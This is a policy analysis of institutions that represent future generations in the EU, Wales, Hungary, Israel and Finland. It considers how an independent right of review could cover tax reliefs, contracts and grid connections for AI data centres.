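In early 2028, the Commission will publish a progress report on its own work. The report may come too late to affect laws on AI infrastructure that the Commission proposed in 2026.

### The call to cover every EU policy

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and civil society, called in October for intergenerational fairness to become a measurable principle in all EU policies, according to its *Measuring and embedding intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking* (2026). The principle would then apply to tax, energy and industrial policy, and so to most of the EU measures that affect how companies build AI.

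According to UGT, her Spanish trade union, Mari Carmen Barrera, who wrote the opinion, told the committee that new EU laws should come with an assessment of their effects on present and future generations. She also wanted a rule against lowering existing social rights, much like the principle Hungarian courts apply to the environment. The committee proposed a European council for intergenerational solidarity, with members from youth organisations, unions, civil society and research.

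This council would be the closest thing to an outside reviewer in the EU plans, but its proposed task is to monitor progress, which it could do without seeing any draft laws. The committee's opinions are advisory, so the Commission can decline the whole proposal.

### The Intergenerational Fairness Index

The Commission announced its Intergenerational Fairness Index alongside the October pledge, and the Joint Research Centre presented it on 9 November in *New JRC tool tracks European policies for the well-being of future generations* (2026). Giufrè (2026) explains in *The EU's new intergenerational fairness index* that it scores all 27 member states on six composite indicators. Two measure social and economic fairness for young people, two measure it for older people, and two cover environmental fairness and the resilience of society. Only the last two mainly concern what one generation leaves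 to the next.

Since 2010, environmental fairness has improved in every country, while economic fairness has changed little on average. Differences between countries in social fairness have narrowed by 21% for young people and 15% for older people. Resilience has fallen since the pandemic.

These figures may help a voter or a journalist ask why a country is falling behind, but they are much less useful for judging a single law. If a government passed a tax holiday for data centres in 2027, the effects of the lost revenue and extra electricity demand would be hard to separate from everything else that affected the country's scores, and the results would arrive after companies had started to build. An index also works best for conditions that change gradually. A small rise in the risk of a catastrophe would not change a country's scores until the catastrophe happened.

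The Commission's own scientists built the index. They have the expertise to do so, but they work for the institution whose policies it may reflect badly on. JESC's *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, a commentary from a Jesuit centre in Brussels, argued before the index was published that its credibility would depend on independence and sound methods. The Commission has made the dashboard public, so outsiders can at least examine the scores.

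Giufrè also describes a separate tool that the ZOE Institute, a German research organisation, uses to rate whether governments have the strategies, institutions and funding to act for the long term. The institute is testing it in five countries, including Germany and Ireland. The tool could show that a country has no one who reviews tax relief on behalf of future generations, but it would not review the relief itself.

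### A test case: the Cloud and AI Development Act

Three months after publishing its strategy, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would simplify the rules for data centres across the EU and directly affect how fast companies build AI infrastructure. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the aim is to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years while keeping the sites sustainable. Many of the data centres would probably still be in use in the 2050s.

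The Commission's impact assessment for the proposal starts from a shortage of computing capacity and the harm this does to European competitiveness (European Commission, *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report*, 2026). That is a reasonable problem for a government to address, and people not yet born could benefit from a richer Europe that depends less on foreign suppliers. But an official who starts from a shortage will naturally compare ways of building more capacity, and has little reason to ask whether building more slowly would be safer.

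It is unclear whether, or how far, the full assessment considers people not yet born. The Commission's guidance on impact assessment refers to fairness between generations and to long-term effects, so its staff had a basis for considering future generations. But Picchi explains that the guidelines are internal instructions and create no legal obligations towards anyone outside the Commission. If the Commission left them out, nobody could challenge the law on that ground alone. A serious analysis would need to cover the buildings' lifetime use of electricity and water, the cost of unused capacity if demand is lower than expected, and who would control the computing power.

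The proposal did face one real check, from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which is made up of Commission officials and experts recruited from outside. The board reviews the quality of impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. Its third opinion on the file, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), was positive. A third opinion suggests that the board was not satisfied with earlier versions and made officials revise them, even though the Commission considered the law a priority.

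The board judges the quality of the evidence, not the merits of the policy, and it does not represent future generations. But it could insist that an assessment look 30 years ahead if the Commission's guidance clearly required that. Its review also ends before the law reaches parliament. Picchi cites researchers who found that amendments by the Parliament and the Council receive weaker analysis, so a late change that relaxed the sustainability rules might receive less scrutiny.

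The Commission is revising its guidance to make lawmaking simpler and faster. The Jesuit centre warned that weaker impact assessments would undermine the strategy's promise. They would also weaken the only routine check in the EU system that is somewhat independent of the officials who draft a proposal.

### The UN declaration and the Global Digital Compact

UN member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. It defines future generations as people who do not yet exist, which makes its subject clearer than that of a youth check. Governments promised to use science, data and foresight to plan further ahead and to prepare their institutions better for future risks. The declaration is not a treaty, no court can enforce it, and no UN body checks national tax or planning laws against it. Governments agreed to review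 progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028, and the EU's progress report is partly meant for that review.

On the same day, UN member states adopted another annex, the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI and other digital technology. Its commitments include designing digital infrastructure sustainably, which could apply to data centres. The compact also led the General Assembly to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's reports can inform policy but not prescribe it, and its work excludes military AI.

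The declaration therefore addresses future generations without involving AI specialists, while the compact's panel of AI specialists has no particular duty to consider people not yet born. In 2025 the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, proposed ways to connect the two. One simple link would be a report from the panel on AI's possible effects over the next 50 years, in time for the 2028 meeting. Governments could request it without creating another body. The report would still be advice, so a finance ministry deciding on a tax holiday could ignore it.

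As of late 2026, the UN Special Envoy for Future Generations is best described as a proposal, though accounts differ on whether the post exists. António Guterres, the secretary-general, proposed it in 2021. In the declaration, governments took note of his proposal, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledged it without adopting it. There is no clear sign that Guterres has since appointed anyone, and the European Commission's strategy discusses the follow-up to the declaration without mentioning an envoy. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

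An envoy could draw attention to long-term risks and press governments to keep their promises. The proposal would not give the envoy a right to see a country's draft laws, so the role would be limited to advocacy.

### How a ministry's choices shape its own assessment

A ministry that assesses its own proposal can make it look good without lying. The ministry must choose how many years to examine, how fast to assume the industry will grow and which effects to mention, and there are often several defensible choices.

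Suppose a finance ministry proposes a 20-year data-centre tax credit that would cost €200 million in its first year. These figures are invented and ignore inflation and discounting.

| What the ministry assumes | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Five years, with no growth in the industry | €1 billion |
| 20 years, with no growth | €4 billion |
| 20 years, with claims growing by 15% a year | €20.5 billion |

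All three figures are for the same tax credit. Officials who use the first can truthfully say that forecasts beyond five years are unreliable. But they work for the minister, who wants the credit, so they have little reason to volunteer the third. Virginia's forecast for its own data centre exemption was far too low, though such errors can be made in good faith.

An outside reviewer could ask for all three estimates and publish an opinion on the choice between them. The reviewer's advantage is independence more than expertise. Most of the data would still come from the ministry, and a reviewer with no right to see the papers might not be able to show that a better estimate was possible.

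Self-assessment has strengths, though. The officials who draft a law know it best, and they can change it before a minister has defended it in public. An outsider usually sees a proposal later, when changing it is embarrassing. Assessment can also become a habit if every ministry has to do it, while a commissioner with a few dozen staff must leave most measures unreviewed. If an Italian official shortened a tax credit because of a question about 2050 on the assessment form, the duty would have worked, but people outside the ministry might never know.

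That makes success hard to measure, and Italy has too little experience to provide evidence either way. The more likely failure is that ministries will fill in the form with a standard sentence. Picchi sees this risk in Italy, where the new assessment could go unnoticed in a longer document that few people read. An observatory made up of representatives from the same ministries would find it awkward to complain.

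Governments can also combine self-assessment with review by another body, as Germany does with its parliamentary council and the EU with its scrutiny board. Officials still start early and use their inside knowledge, and they have a reason to do the work properly because someone else will read it. Italy could move in this direction without a new institution by requiring ministries to publish their assessments and letting the observatory include members from outside the government. Neither change would apply to decree-laws unless parliament also removed their exemption.

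## What advice alone achieved, and what stronger powers cost

Italy's observatory, like most bodies that governments have set up to represent future generations, can only make recommendations. Hungary and Israel gave their bodies stronger powers and later took them away. Several political scientists have concluded from those two cases that an office strong enough to matter will not last, but the evidence is thin, and weak offices often don't last either.

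### The cases compared

Two advisory bodies join the main cases in the table: Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future and the UK's former Sustainable Development Commission.

| Body | Mandate | Reach over tax, purchasing and infrastructure | Strongest power | Who appoints and funds it | Result | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh commissioner | Well-being of future generations, across 55 public bodies | Welsh purchasing, planning and business rates | Formal review with a duty to respond | Welsh ministers | Some part in purchasing reform; no pause on data centres | Since 2016 |
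| Israeli commissioner | Twelve fields, including science and technology | Bills on any of the three, but not contracts or permits | Time to study a bill, which could delay it | Parliament | Intervened on 93 bills; effect of delays hard to trace | 2001–2006 |
| Hungarian ombudsman | Right to a healthy environment | Permits and land use; advice on the budget | Court action | Parliament | Supreme Court annulled a radar station's licence | 2008–2011 |
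| Hungarian deputy ombudsman | Natural resources and cultural objects | Similar subjects, through the chief ombudsman | Proposing a constitutional challenge to the chief | Parliament elects; the chief's office supplies staff and money | Evidence used in a 2025 climate ruling | Since 2012 |
| Finnish committee | Long-term issues and technology | Any subject it chooses, as advice | Reports to parliament | Parliament | Governments often adopted its views | Since 1993 |
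| UK commission | Sustainable development | Advice on departments' plans | Published criticism | UK and devolved governments | Unclear | 2000–2011 |
| Italian observatory | Generational effects of new laws | Government bills with social or environmental effects | Non-binding recommendations | Ministries choose members; no budget | None visible yet | Since 2026 |

Some institutions controlled by parliaments have survived and others have not, and the same is true of those controlled by ministers. Parliaments ran Israel's office, which no longer exists, and Finland's, which is the oldest in the table. Ministers closed the UK commission but have kept the Welsh office. None of the seven institutions has had a say over everything a data centre developer needs, from tax relief to a grid connection.

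### Why governments can ignore advice

An advocacy-only office can advise, report and campaign, but it cannot compel, delay or challenge a decision. The Welsh commissioner has only these powers when he acts outside a section 20 review, as he did when he called for a pause on AI data centres. Several problems weaken such advice, and solving one does not solve the others.

Advice often comes too late. The company behind the Nant Helen site began looking for a data centre partner 14 months before Derek Walker's call, and no law required ministers to warn him. His energy review will probably also come too late for that site. According to Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026), his office will write up the findings between April and June 2027.

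An adviser may also have to argue without seeing the relevant documents. In a survey of 25 bodies, Rose found that they very rarely had a right to see undisclosed information. Walker can demand documents only within a formal review, so he had no right to see what ministers and the private investor were discussing. Campaigners have the same difficulty. In *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, Shipton quotes Ross Evans, chief executive of the charity CPRW, on the "secretive nature" of how such projects come about.

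A government can reply to a recommendation without committing to anything. Welsh ministers answered Walker's 2025 request for a commission on AI with "Not applicable". A legal duty to give reasons demands only slightly more. After the procurement review, ministers met that duty by choosing an "alternative course of action" on three recommendations. Even specialists overrate this duty. Dirth and Kormann da Silva (2022) list the Welsh recommendations as binding in *Building Our Common Future*, a report commissioned by the Welsh commissioner, although public bodies can reject them.

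A government can weaken an office by cutting its budget or keeping it small, without changing its legal powers. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) describes how the members of Malta's Guardian of Future Generations resigned because they had so little money. The government then increased the budget and staff, so resigning worked better than advice might have. The Welsh office's funding peaked at £1.8 million a year under Sophie Howe, according to Averchenkova and colleagues, and the office now receives about £1.6 million from the ministers it scrutinises.

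Limited resources also affect what Walker can examine. His energy review covers only six councils and four regional committees out of the 55 public bodies, and a researcher from the Institute of Welsh Affairs is doing most of the analysis. The review does not cover the Welsh Government, so ministers will probably not have to give a reasoned reply even if the review deals with data centres' electricity use.

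A mandate limited to one country misses relevant policies made elsewhere. In autumn 2026 the UK chancellor, John Healey, announced a "data centre covenant". Corbett explains in *Healey keen for more UK data centres* that owners must invest in local communities, create local jobs and protect water supplies. In return they get grid connections and may generate power on site while they wait. These conditions overlap with several of Walker's requests to Welsh ministers, but the 2015 Act does not cover the Treasury, so Walker had no formal role in judging whether they were strict enough.

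These offices also have little technical knowledge of AI. Hungary's first ombudsman employed mostly lawyers, with some social and natural scientists. The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has about 28 staff to cover everything from food to culture, and the AI chapter in its latest annual report is three pages long. In January 2026 a Senedd member asked how Wales was preparing for the water that AI data centres would use. The Welsh Government replied that its own Strategic AI Advisory Group would provide expert advice (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026). A commissioner without similar expertise would find it hard to dispute that group's conclusions.

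Stronger legal powers could secure earlier notice, more papers and more serious replies, but they would not provide an AI researcher or a grid engineer. The Senedd also could not extend those powers to the UK Treasury without the UK government's consent.

### What advice can do

Advice can put a subject on the political agenda. Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members from all parties in parliament, but little formal power. Yet Jones and colleagues found that it influenced parliament's agenda and that governments tended to adopt its responses to their long-range reports. The researchers credit its cross-party support and close ties to the rest of parliament. However, its members are sitting politicians with a good idea of what a government will accept, so frequent adoption does not show that the committee changed many decisions.

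The Welsh evidence has a similar weakness. Walker pointed out in May 2026 that the new government's commitments reflected some of his recommendations, including one for a national food strategy. But Plaid Cymru's manifesto already promised more Welsh vegetables in schools. His office may have influenced the manifesto, or the party may have reached the same view without him.

An adviser can also give opponents a public argument. CPRW, a charity, backed Walker's call for a pause within two weeks and raised its concerns with a cabinet minister, Llyr Gruffydd. It might have opposed many of these sites anyway, but it could now cite an independent official. It did not get what it wanted, and another minister announced the data centre talks at Nant Helen before the meeting with Gruffydd took place.

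Changing officials' habits takes longer. Averchenkova and colleagues examined this in a chapter on commissioners and similar bodies, part of a June 2026 report for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed seven practitioners, researchers and advocates anonymously. One interviewee described looking for "frustrated champions", officials who knew a better way of working but could not get their organisation to adopt it. The Welsh Act gave these officials a law to cite, and the commissioner publicised their work and asked senior managers to remove obstacles.

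One director of estates used this approach when moving to a new office, changing the purchasing rules so that all the furniture was recycled and the carpet came from a social enterprise. This was a small purchase, but an official buying an AI system could use the same law to question the length of the contract or the cost of leaving it.

It is unclear how far such habits have spread. One interviewee said the Welsh office's impact took at least eight years to become measurable. That is a long wait when companies are building data centres so quickly. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that, ten years after the Act, Walker was "frustrated at progress" and the Wales Audit Office warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change".

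Averchenkova and colleagues also credit the Welsh office with a key role in cancelling the M4 relief road and some part in a new school curriculum and a basic income pilot, though they acknowledge that its influence is hard to separate from other causes. Ministers were willing to take all three decisions, which suggests advice works best when it supports what a government is already inclined to do.

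The evidence from climate policy is more encouraging. Expert councils such as the UK's Climate Change Committee cannot stop a policy either, but research in several countries found that they had brought longer-term thinking into climate policy. Averchenkova, who carried out much of that research, reports that 24 European countries have such a council or a law to create one. These councils work on a single subject and have greenhouse gas emissions as an agreed measure of progress, while an adviser on AI infrastructure would have no equivalent measure.

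### Do powerful offices close sooner?

Jones and colleagues studied bodies in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales. They judged success by a body's impact on decisions, its effect on public debate and how long it lasted. They concluded that politicians tend to reject institutions that receive "too much power, too early". They saw this as a dilemma, because the bodies politicians will tolerate seem too weak to bring about the changes future generations need.

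The two examples given of rejection are Hungary and Israel. Counting longevity as success also favours quiet offices, even if they change little.

Rose tested the claim more systematically on eight independent offices. Governments choose the members of these offices mainly for their expertise. He called an office strong if it was based on an act of parliament and had at least one hard power, such as a right to sue. Of the three strong offices, those in Israel and Hungary closed, while the Welsh commissioner survived. The UK commission and France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, two of the five weak offices, also closed.

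Two of the three strong offices closed (67%), compared with two of the five weak ones (40%), but the difference could easily be chance. If four of the eight offices had closed at random, at least two of the strong ones would have been among them half the time (in 35 of the 70 possible combinations). The comparison would also have reversed if the Knesset had appointed a successor to Shlomo Shoham and kept the office, because only one of the three strong offices would then have closed.

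Rose also scored each office on up to 21 formal features, including its powers, its access to government and its legal basis. Hungary's first ombudsman scored 19 and Israel's commissioner 15. Hungary's deputy ombudsman scored 13 and the Welsh commissioner 12, and both offices survive. But the French council had the lowest score, 6, and stopped work after about two years. Rose concluded that offices last best when they have moderate power and when they and politicians depend on each other to some degree.

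His larger survey of 25 bodies, nine of which have closed, gives better evidence about weak ones. The two bodies with the most formal power closed, and so did the four with the least. If the nine closures had been random, there would have been a 12% chance that they included both of the strongest bodies and a 1% chance that they included all four of the weakest. These percentages exaggerate the evidence, because the groups were chosen after the results were known and one of the very weak bodies, an earlier Welsh commissioner, was always meant to be temporary. Even so, the survey doesn't support the idea that having little power protects a body from closure.

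Weak offices can close for several reasons. The president of the French council resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and the government did not refill its positions. The UK commission had 60 staff, about twice as many as the Welsh office, but it was not established by an act of parliament, so ministers could close it easily. Jones and colleagues suspect that its criticism of the government contributed to the decision to close it, even though it had no power over ministers.

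An institution's survival can also hide a loss of purpose. Germany's parliamentary council still exists, but Dirth and Kormann da Silva report that it now assesses the government's progress against the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in 2015, instead of fairness between generations. The goals cover a much wider range of aims.

### Why the cases are hard to interpret

Some philosophers had argued that a short-sighted democracy would never create a strong office for future generations, so Rose examined the conditions in which the three strong offices began. He looked at the number of governing parties, how easily institutions could change, economic growth, unemployment and public values. Conditions were favourable on four of these five measures in Wales, one in Hungary and none in Israel.

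The philosophers were too pessimistic, since the two strongest offices began in difficult conditions. Of the three strong offices, the Welsh one had both the least power and the most favourable start, and either could explain why it survived.

All the closures in Rose's study happened around the time of a change of government. Hungary's new government was rewriting the constitution, while budget cuts were part of the argument for closure in Israel and the UK. A change of government does not fully explain a closure, because Finland's committee has survived several. The Welsh office has been tested much less, because Labour led every Welsh government from the office's creation until May 2026.

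Cross-party support may help an office survive such changes, and Averchenkova and colleagues' interviewees mentioned it more consistently than any other protection. But all five parties in Hungary's parliament backed the idea of an ombudsman in 2007, and the office lost its strongest powers within five years. An office probably needs politicians who will defend it later, as well as broad support when it begins.

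The studies also reuse the same few cases, so their agreement adds little new evidence. Sarakbi's *Governing for the Future* (2021) draws lessons for Wales from Finland, the UK, Israel, Hungary and Singapore, all of which Jones and colleagues had already discussed. Averchenkova and colleagues rely on Israel and Hungary when they warn that stronger powers attract opposition.

Rose's scores measure formal powers rather than actual influence, and they weight most features equally. Hungary's deputy ombudsman scores higher than the Welsh commissioner, partly because Hungary's constitution mentions the post, but the deputy must persuade a superior before a case can go to court. Rose also relied on documents in English, French and German, so he may have missed bodies documented only in other languages.

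### What stronger powers cost

An office can be worth having even if it does not last. Hungary's first ombudsman kept its original powers for about three years, but by its own estimate it changed roughly 13 official decisions in the first year. After ten years, the Welsh office still cannot point to a major decision that clearly depended on its advice.

This matters for AI because governments are now agreeing tax reliefs and power connections that will last for decades. Five years of an office that can delay or challenge these agreements might do more for people not yet born than thirty years of one that only gives advice. But a backlash could leave future generations with no representative at all, as happened in Israel, or make it harder to create another. Strong powers can also cause problems while an office exists, such as Shoham's private bargaining over bills or the culture of compliance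 that Welsh health bodies fear.

The type of power may matter more than the amount. Rose's survey includes four bodies with any hard power. The two that could delay a bill or go to court have closed, while the Welsh and Belgian bodies, which can only demand reasons, survive. The Belgian council has existed since 1997. Averchenkova and colleagues favour a similar compromise, requiring governments to consider advice at important stages and publicly explain any refusal to follow it.

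## How a right of review could be written, and the objection that nobody elected the reviewer

Besides a duty to explain a refusal, a law creating a full right of review would have to specify who the reviewers are, which decisions they see, how early they see them and whether they can delay them. Philosophers' proposals range from a veto to a written forecast, and several parliaments have set up committees to consider the long term.

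### A veto for randomly chosen citizens

In *Guardians of the Future* (2012), the philosopher Rupert Read admired Hungary's first ombudsman but thought the office had too little control over new laws. He proposed a third house of the UK Parliament, made up of Guardians chosen by lottery from the electoral register, as jurors are. People could opt out. Those who accepted would train for about a year, then serve a single term of roughly five to eight years.

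The Guardians could veto all or part of a new law that threatened the basic needs and fundamental interests of future people. They could also make parliament review an existing law. A bill might reach them only if a small percentage of the upper house flagged it, which would limit their workload. The Supreme Court could decide whether they had followed proper procedure and stayed within their remit, but could not overrule their judgement. If a veto stood, the government would have to change its bill and try again.

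A veto over laws would cover a tax holiday for data centres but not an AI contract or a grid connection. Read also suggests a power to review major administrative decisions, and local Guardians who would oversee councils' planning decisions. Together, these would cover many more of the decisions a data centre developer depends on.

Read favours 12 Guardians but sees a case for any number from about 7 to 144. A small random panel can easily differ from the public by chance. If 40% of people opposed new data centres, a random panel of 12 would have a majority against them about 16% of the time. With 144 members, the chance falls below 1%. Discussion might change the members' minds, but a country that let 12 people block laws permanently would risk having the result depend on who happened to be selected. Read thought early adoption unlikely, according to Angus Hanton, who reported on the proposal's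 launch at the House of Commons.

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by John and MacAskill, imagines an upper house that would also consist mainly of randomly chosen citizens. Decades later, the state would set their pensions according to how well things had turned out. This would give them a personal stake in distant results, but it would reward some achievements badly. If members cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, their pensions would probably be the same, because the catastrophe was unlikely either way. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and see it as a reform for the coming decades and centuries.

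### A delay that elected members could call

The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposes in *Constitutional Experiments* (2009) to give the power to legislators whom voters can remove. One-third of them could postpone a bill until after the next election, or require a referendum on it one to two years later. They would first have to present enough evidence to suggest that the bill could seriously harm future people. Their opponents would then have to show that the fear was unfounded. If the two sides still disagreed, a smaller group, perhaps 10% of members, could ask a constitutional court to reject the delay.

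Ekeli expects much of the effect to come before anyone uses the rule. A government that fears a long delay has reason to consult the minority early, soften the bill or drop it. A delay also gives voters and politicians time to gather information and think of alternatives.

The American tax law of July 2025 shows how strong this power would be. It passed the House by only four votes, so its opponents had the third they would have needed. With a convincing case about future harm, they could have delayed it for 16 months, until the elections of November 2026. Most parliaments have an opposition of that size, and it would be tempted to argue that any bill it disliked would affect the distant future.

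Ekeli takes the risk of abuse seriously, but he thinks the need for a prima facie case would discourage it and that voters would punish obvious obstruction. Even insincere opponents would have to argue in public about future people, which might improve the debate. The court would probably be the main safeguard, but judges would then have to decide which forecasts of harm are believable, and that would be especially hard when the forecasts concern advanced AI.

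Denmark's constitution already contains milder rules. One-third of parliament's members can call a referendum on a bill it has passed, and two-fifths can postpone a final vote by 12 weekdays. But tax bills are exempt from referendums, and some are exempt from postponement too.

Another option is a separate council that can delay laws. The political scientist Tine Stein proposed an ecological council of this kind. Parliament would elect its members for a single nine-year term. Ekeli likes the delay but doubts the council would be independent, because parties would try to fill it with their own supporters, and would try harder if it could delay laws for longer.

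### Written forecasts and citizens' advice

John and MacAskill recommend starting with weaker powers, partly because Hungary and Israel abandoned stronger ones. One of their proposals, the posterity impact statement, would accompany any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. A law could require a statement for every bill, or only when a minority of legislators or a court asked for one.

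They would set no final year for the forecast and would use a zero rate of pure time preference, so officials could not count a harm in 2130 as less serious than the same harm in 2030 just because it comes later, but could give it less weight if it was less certain. Expected benefits could offset expected costs, which is fair but creates a problem in AI policy. A ministry could claim that a data centre subsidy would speed up medical research, and value the resulting cures so highly that they outweighed almost any cost.

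John and MacAskill also point to a useful clause in Lord Bird's UK bill, which was introduced in the House of Lords but did not become law. A public body changing its spending or policy would have had to publish an assessment covering at least 25 years, or its reasons for not needing one. Italy's law does not require ministries to explain a decision not to do an assessment.

One proposal would add a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and be paid about as much as legislators. The assembly would choose its own subjects and give advice that the government could reject. Its proponents also want research institutes inside government to provide technical knowledge. The US Congress had such an institute, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional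 staff found its reports useful or very useful. A similar body could supply the AI expertise that the Welsh commissioner's small office lacks.

### Committees for the future

The objection that nobody elected the reviewer has less force against a parliamentary committee, because voters chose its members. Finland's long-standing committee replies to the government's long-range reports while policy choices are still open, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*.

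The Finnish committee does not scrutinise bills (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *The Committee for the Future, Finnish Parliament*, 2014). A former vice-chair, cited in Anderson's *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, listed this among the committee's weaknesses, along with its staff of three and a reputation that puts off ambitious members. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from EPTA, a network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments, treats the limit as a strength and warns that routine legal work would spoil the committee's character as a think tank.

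That freedom lets the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future take up new technology early. Its report *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022) came out eight months before ChatGPT and includes the committee's written conversation with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. But parliament could pass tax relief for data centres without the committee examining it.

The committee proposed for Wales would work more closely on legislation. In *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, suggests that it examine bills and spending, publish advisory statements on laws that ministers are still developing, and promote amendments. He could be its main professional adviser, much as the Auditor General advises the public accounts committee. The chairs of all the other committees might sit on it and take turns leading it for six or 12 months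 each. This would spread long-term thinking around the Senedd, but the leader could change mid-inquiry. Walker repeated his request to the newly elected Senedd in Business News Wales' *Wales Must Think 100 Years Ahead Not 100 Days*.

Reading bills takes time. The Paraguayan Senate's advisory committee on science, technology and the future, whose remit includes AI, received 28 bills and government policies in 2023–24 and gave opinions on nine, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025). Governing parties also often hold a majority on committees, and may be reluctant to criticise their own ministers' tax plans.

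### An illustrative right of review

Many countries have made legal promises to future people without saying how to keep them. Alemanno (2024) reports in *Protecting Future People's Future* that 81 of 196 constitutions mention future generations and about 32 of those impose a duty. He argues that legal texts and scattered new institutions are not enough unless people can hold decision-makers to account.

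The right of review below is an illustration with invented figures. No country has all of it, but each part has some precedent in law.

| Part | Illustrative rule | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measure would give AI computing at least £100 million of public support over its lifetime, or serve at least 100 MW of new electrical load | Texas sets a minimum investment for its data centre tax relief |
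| Early notice | The government sends the reviewer a draft 60 days before it introduces a bill, invites bids or adopts a rule | Knesset staff sent Israel's commissioner every bill |
| Papers | The reviewer receives the relevant papers within 10 days, including confidential ones | Hungary's first ombudsman could inspect business secrets |
| Opinion | The reviewer finishes an opinion within 40 days of receiving the papers, and publishes it when the government announces the measure | The UK's budget watchdog publishes its view of tax costings on Budget day |
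| Reply | The minister answers each recommendation within 30 days and gives reasons | Recipients had 30 days to answer Hungary's ombudsman |
| Delay | At the reviewer's request, one-third of a parliamentary committee can postpone the final decision once, by up to 30 days | Israel's commissioner had "reasonable time" to study a bill |
| Court | The reviewer can ask a judge whether the government followed these steps, but not whether the policy is wise | Judges already review whether public bodies follow required procedures |

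An independent reviewer would write the opinion, but elected members would decide whether to delay. Ekeli's one-third threshold would stop the governing parties from blocking every request. The fixed 30-day limit would answer the main complaint about Israel's open-ended "reasonable time". If the reviewer and a minister privately agreed on a change, both would have to publish it, so that the reviewer could not quietly drop the opinion in exchange for a concession.

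Parliament should also have to renew the thresholds every few years, because a limit in megawatts may make little sense in 2035 if chips have become much more efficient. Stix (2021) warns in *Foundations for the Future* that institutions for governing AI are hard to change once they exist, and that early design choices can constrain later policy.

### One tax relief from draft to vote

Suppose a government wants to exempt AI servers from sales tax for 15 years. The finance ministry expects the exemption to cost £40 million a year, or £600 million in total, so the review applies. The ministry sends the reviewer the draft in confidence on day 0 and the forecasts by day 10. It also names the companies it expects to claim the exemption, and the reviewer may read those names but not publish them.

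By day 50 the reviewer has found that the forecast assumes no growth. If claims grew by 20% a year, the total would be about £2.9 billion. The reviewer recommends a cap of £100 million a year, which would reduce that figure to about £1.3 billion, and a fresh vote after five years. With the fresh vote, parliament would commit only about £300 million at the start. (These totals ignore inflation and discounting.)

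The opinion would cover more than money. It might address who will control the new computing power, whether operators should have to allow safety tests of frontier models, and how far the exemption would speed up AI. It may speed AI up very little, since even the large American write-offs probably have a small effect on timing.

The government introduces the bill on day 60, and the reviewer publishes the opinion the same day, so no company learns of the exemption early and postpones its purchases. On day 85 the minister accepts the cap but rejects the five-year vote, because investors want a longer promise. Parliament plans its final vote for day 90. If the reviewer thinks the minister has ignored an important point, a third of the committee can move the vote to day 120. Parliament can then pass the exemption exactly as the minister wanted it.

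A late amendment could make the opinion out of date. If a member proposed doubling the exemption on day 88, the reviewer would need a right to publish a short update before the vote.

The court would have a small role, in which it could order the ministry to hand over a missing forecast. A UK judge would not strike down an Act of Parliament because ministers had skipped a required step, so court action would be more useful against contracts, regulations and grid rules.

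### Contracts and grid connections

For a contract, the reviewer would need the draft before the buyer invited bids. The reviewer could give a second, shorter opinion before signature, with the bidders' prices removed. Any delay would have to end before the bids expired. The buyer would normally sign without a vote in parliament, so the responsible minister or public body would reply to the reviewer.

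A network company or energy regulator may decide the order of the grid queue, so the law would have to bind them as well as ministers. Delaying one connection to review it would affect other applicants and might lead the developer to build gas turbines on site. It would be better to review the rule that gives AI projects priority before anyone relies on it, because by the time a single 300 MW connection came up for review, it would be too late to question the rule. The reviewer would have to keep some network plans secret, because an attacker could use them to find weak points in the grid.

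### Where the right would fail

A minister could call a data centre a defence project and withhold the papers. The law could at least require the government to publish how many measures it kept secret each year.

Governments sometimes have to act within days, so the law would need an exception for emergencies, and ministers would be tempted to overuse it. To limit this, emergency measures could expire after six months unless the government completed the review. Investors would then know not to rely on a tax relief too soon. Expiry would be much less effective for a contract, because the supplier could still demand payment or compensation after the six months.

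Some projects would move abroad. A review of three or four months is short compared with a wait of several years for a grid connection, and much of it can take place while officials are still drafting. Projects are more likely to move where a neighbouring state offers the same relief immediately. The reviewer should count the loss of a project, and the chance that it goes ahead under weaker safety rules, as possible harms of the advice.

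The threshold for triggering a review would be difficult to set. At 100 MW, the review would cover all five of the main Welsh data centre proposals. At 250 MW, it would cover only Bridgend and Anglesey. The other three would not be reviewed, although together they come to about 500 MW, more than three times the capacity of all Welsh data centres in 2024. Developers could also avoid a 100 MW threshold by splitting a 180 MW site into two of 90 MW, so the law would have to count linked projects together. At 5 MW, a small office would spend its time on routine cases.

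A trigger based on forecasts would miss some of the worst mistakes. Virginia's original forecast for its exemption, for example, was far too low to have triggered a review. The law should therefore also require a review if the actual cost later passes the threshold.

### The objection that nobody elected the reviewer

Yariv Levin, who led the repeal of Israel's commission, objected to an unelected official telling elected members what was good for future generations. A fuller version of his objection has four premises:

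1. Future people cannot appoint or dismiss anyone who speaks for them.
2. Nobody knows what they will want.
3. Today's decisions affect who will exist, so there is no fixed group to represent.
4. An unelected office could entrench one ideology by presenting it as the interest of the future.

The conclusion is that such an office has no right to influence what elected politicians decide.

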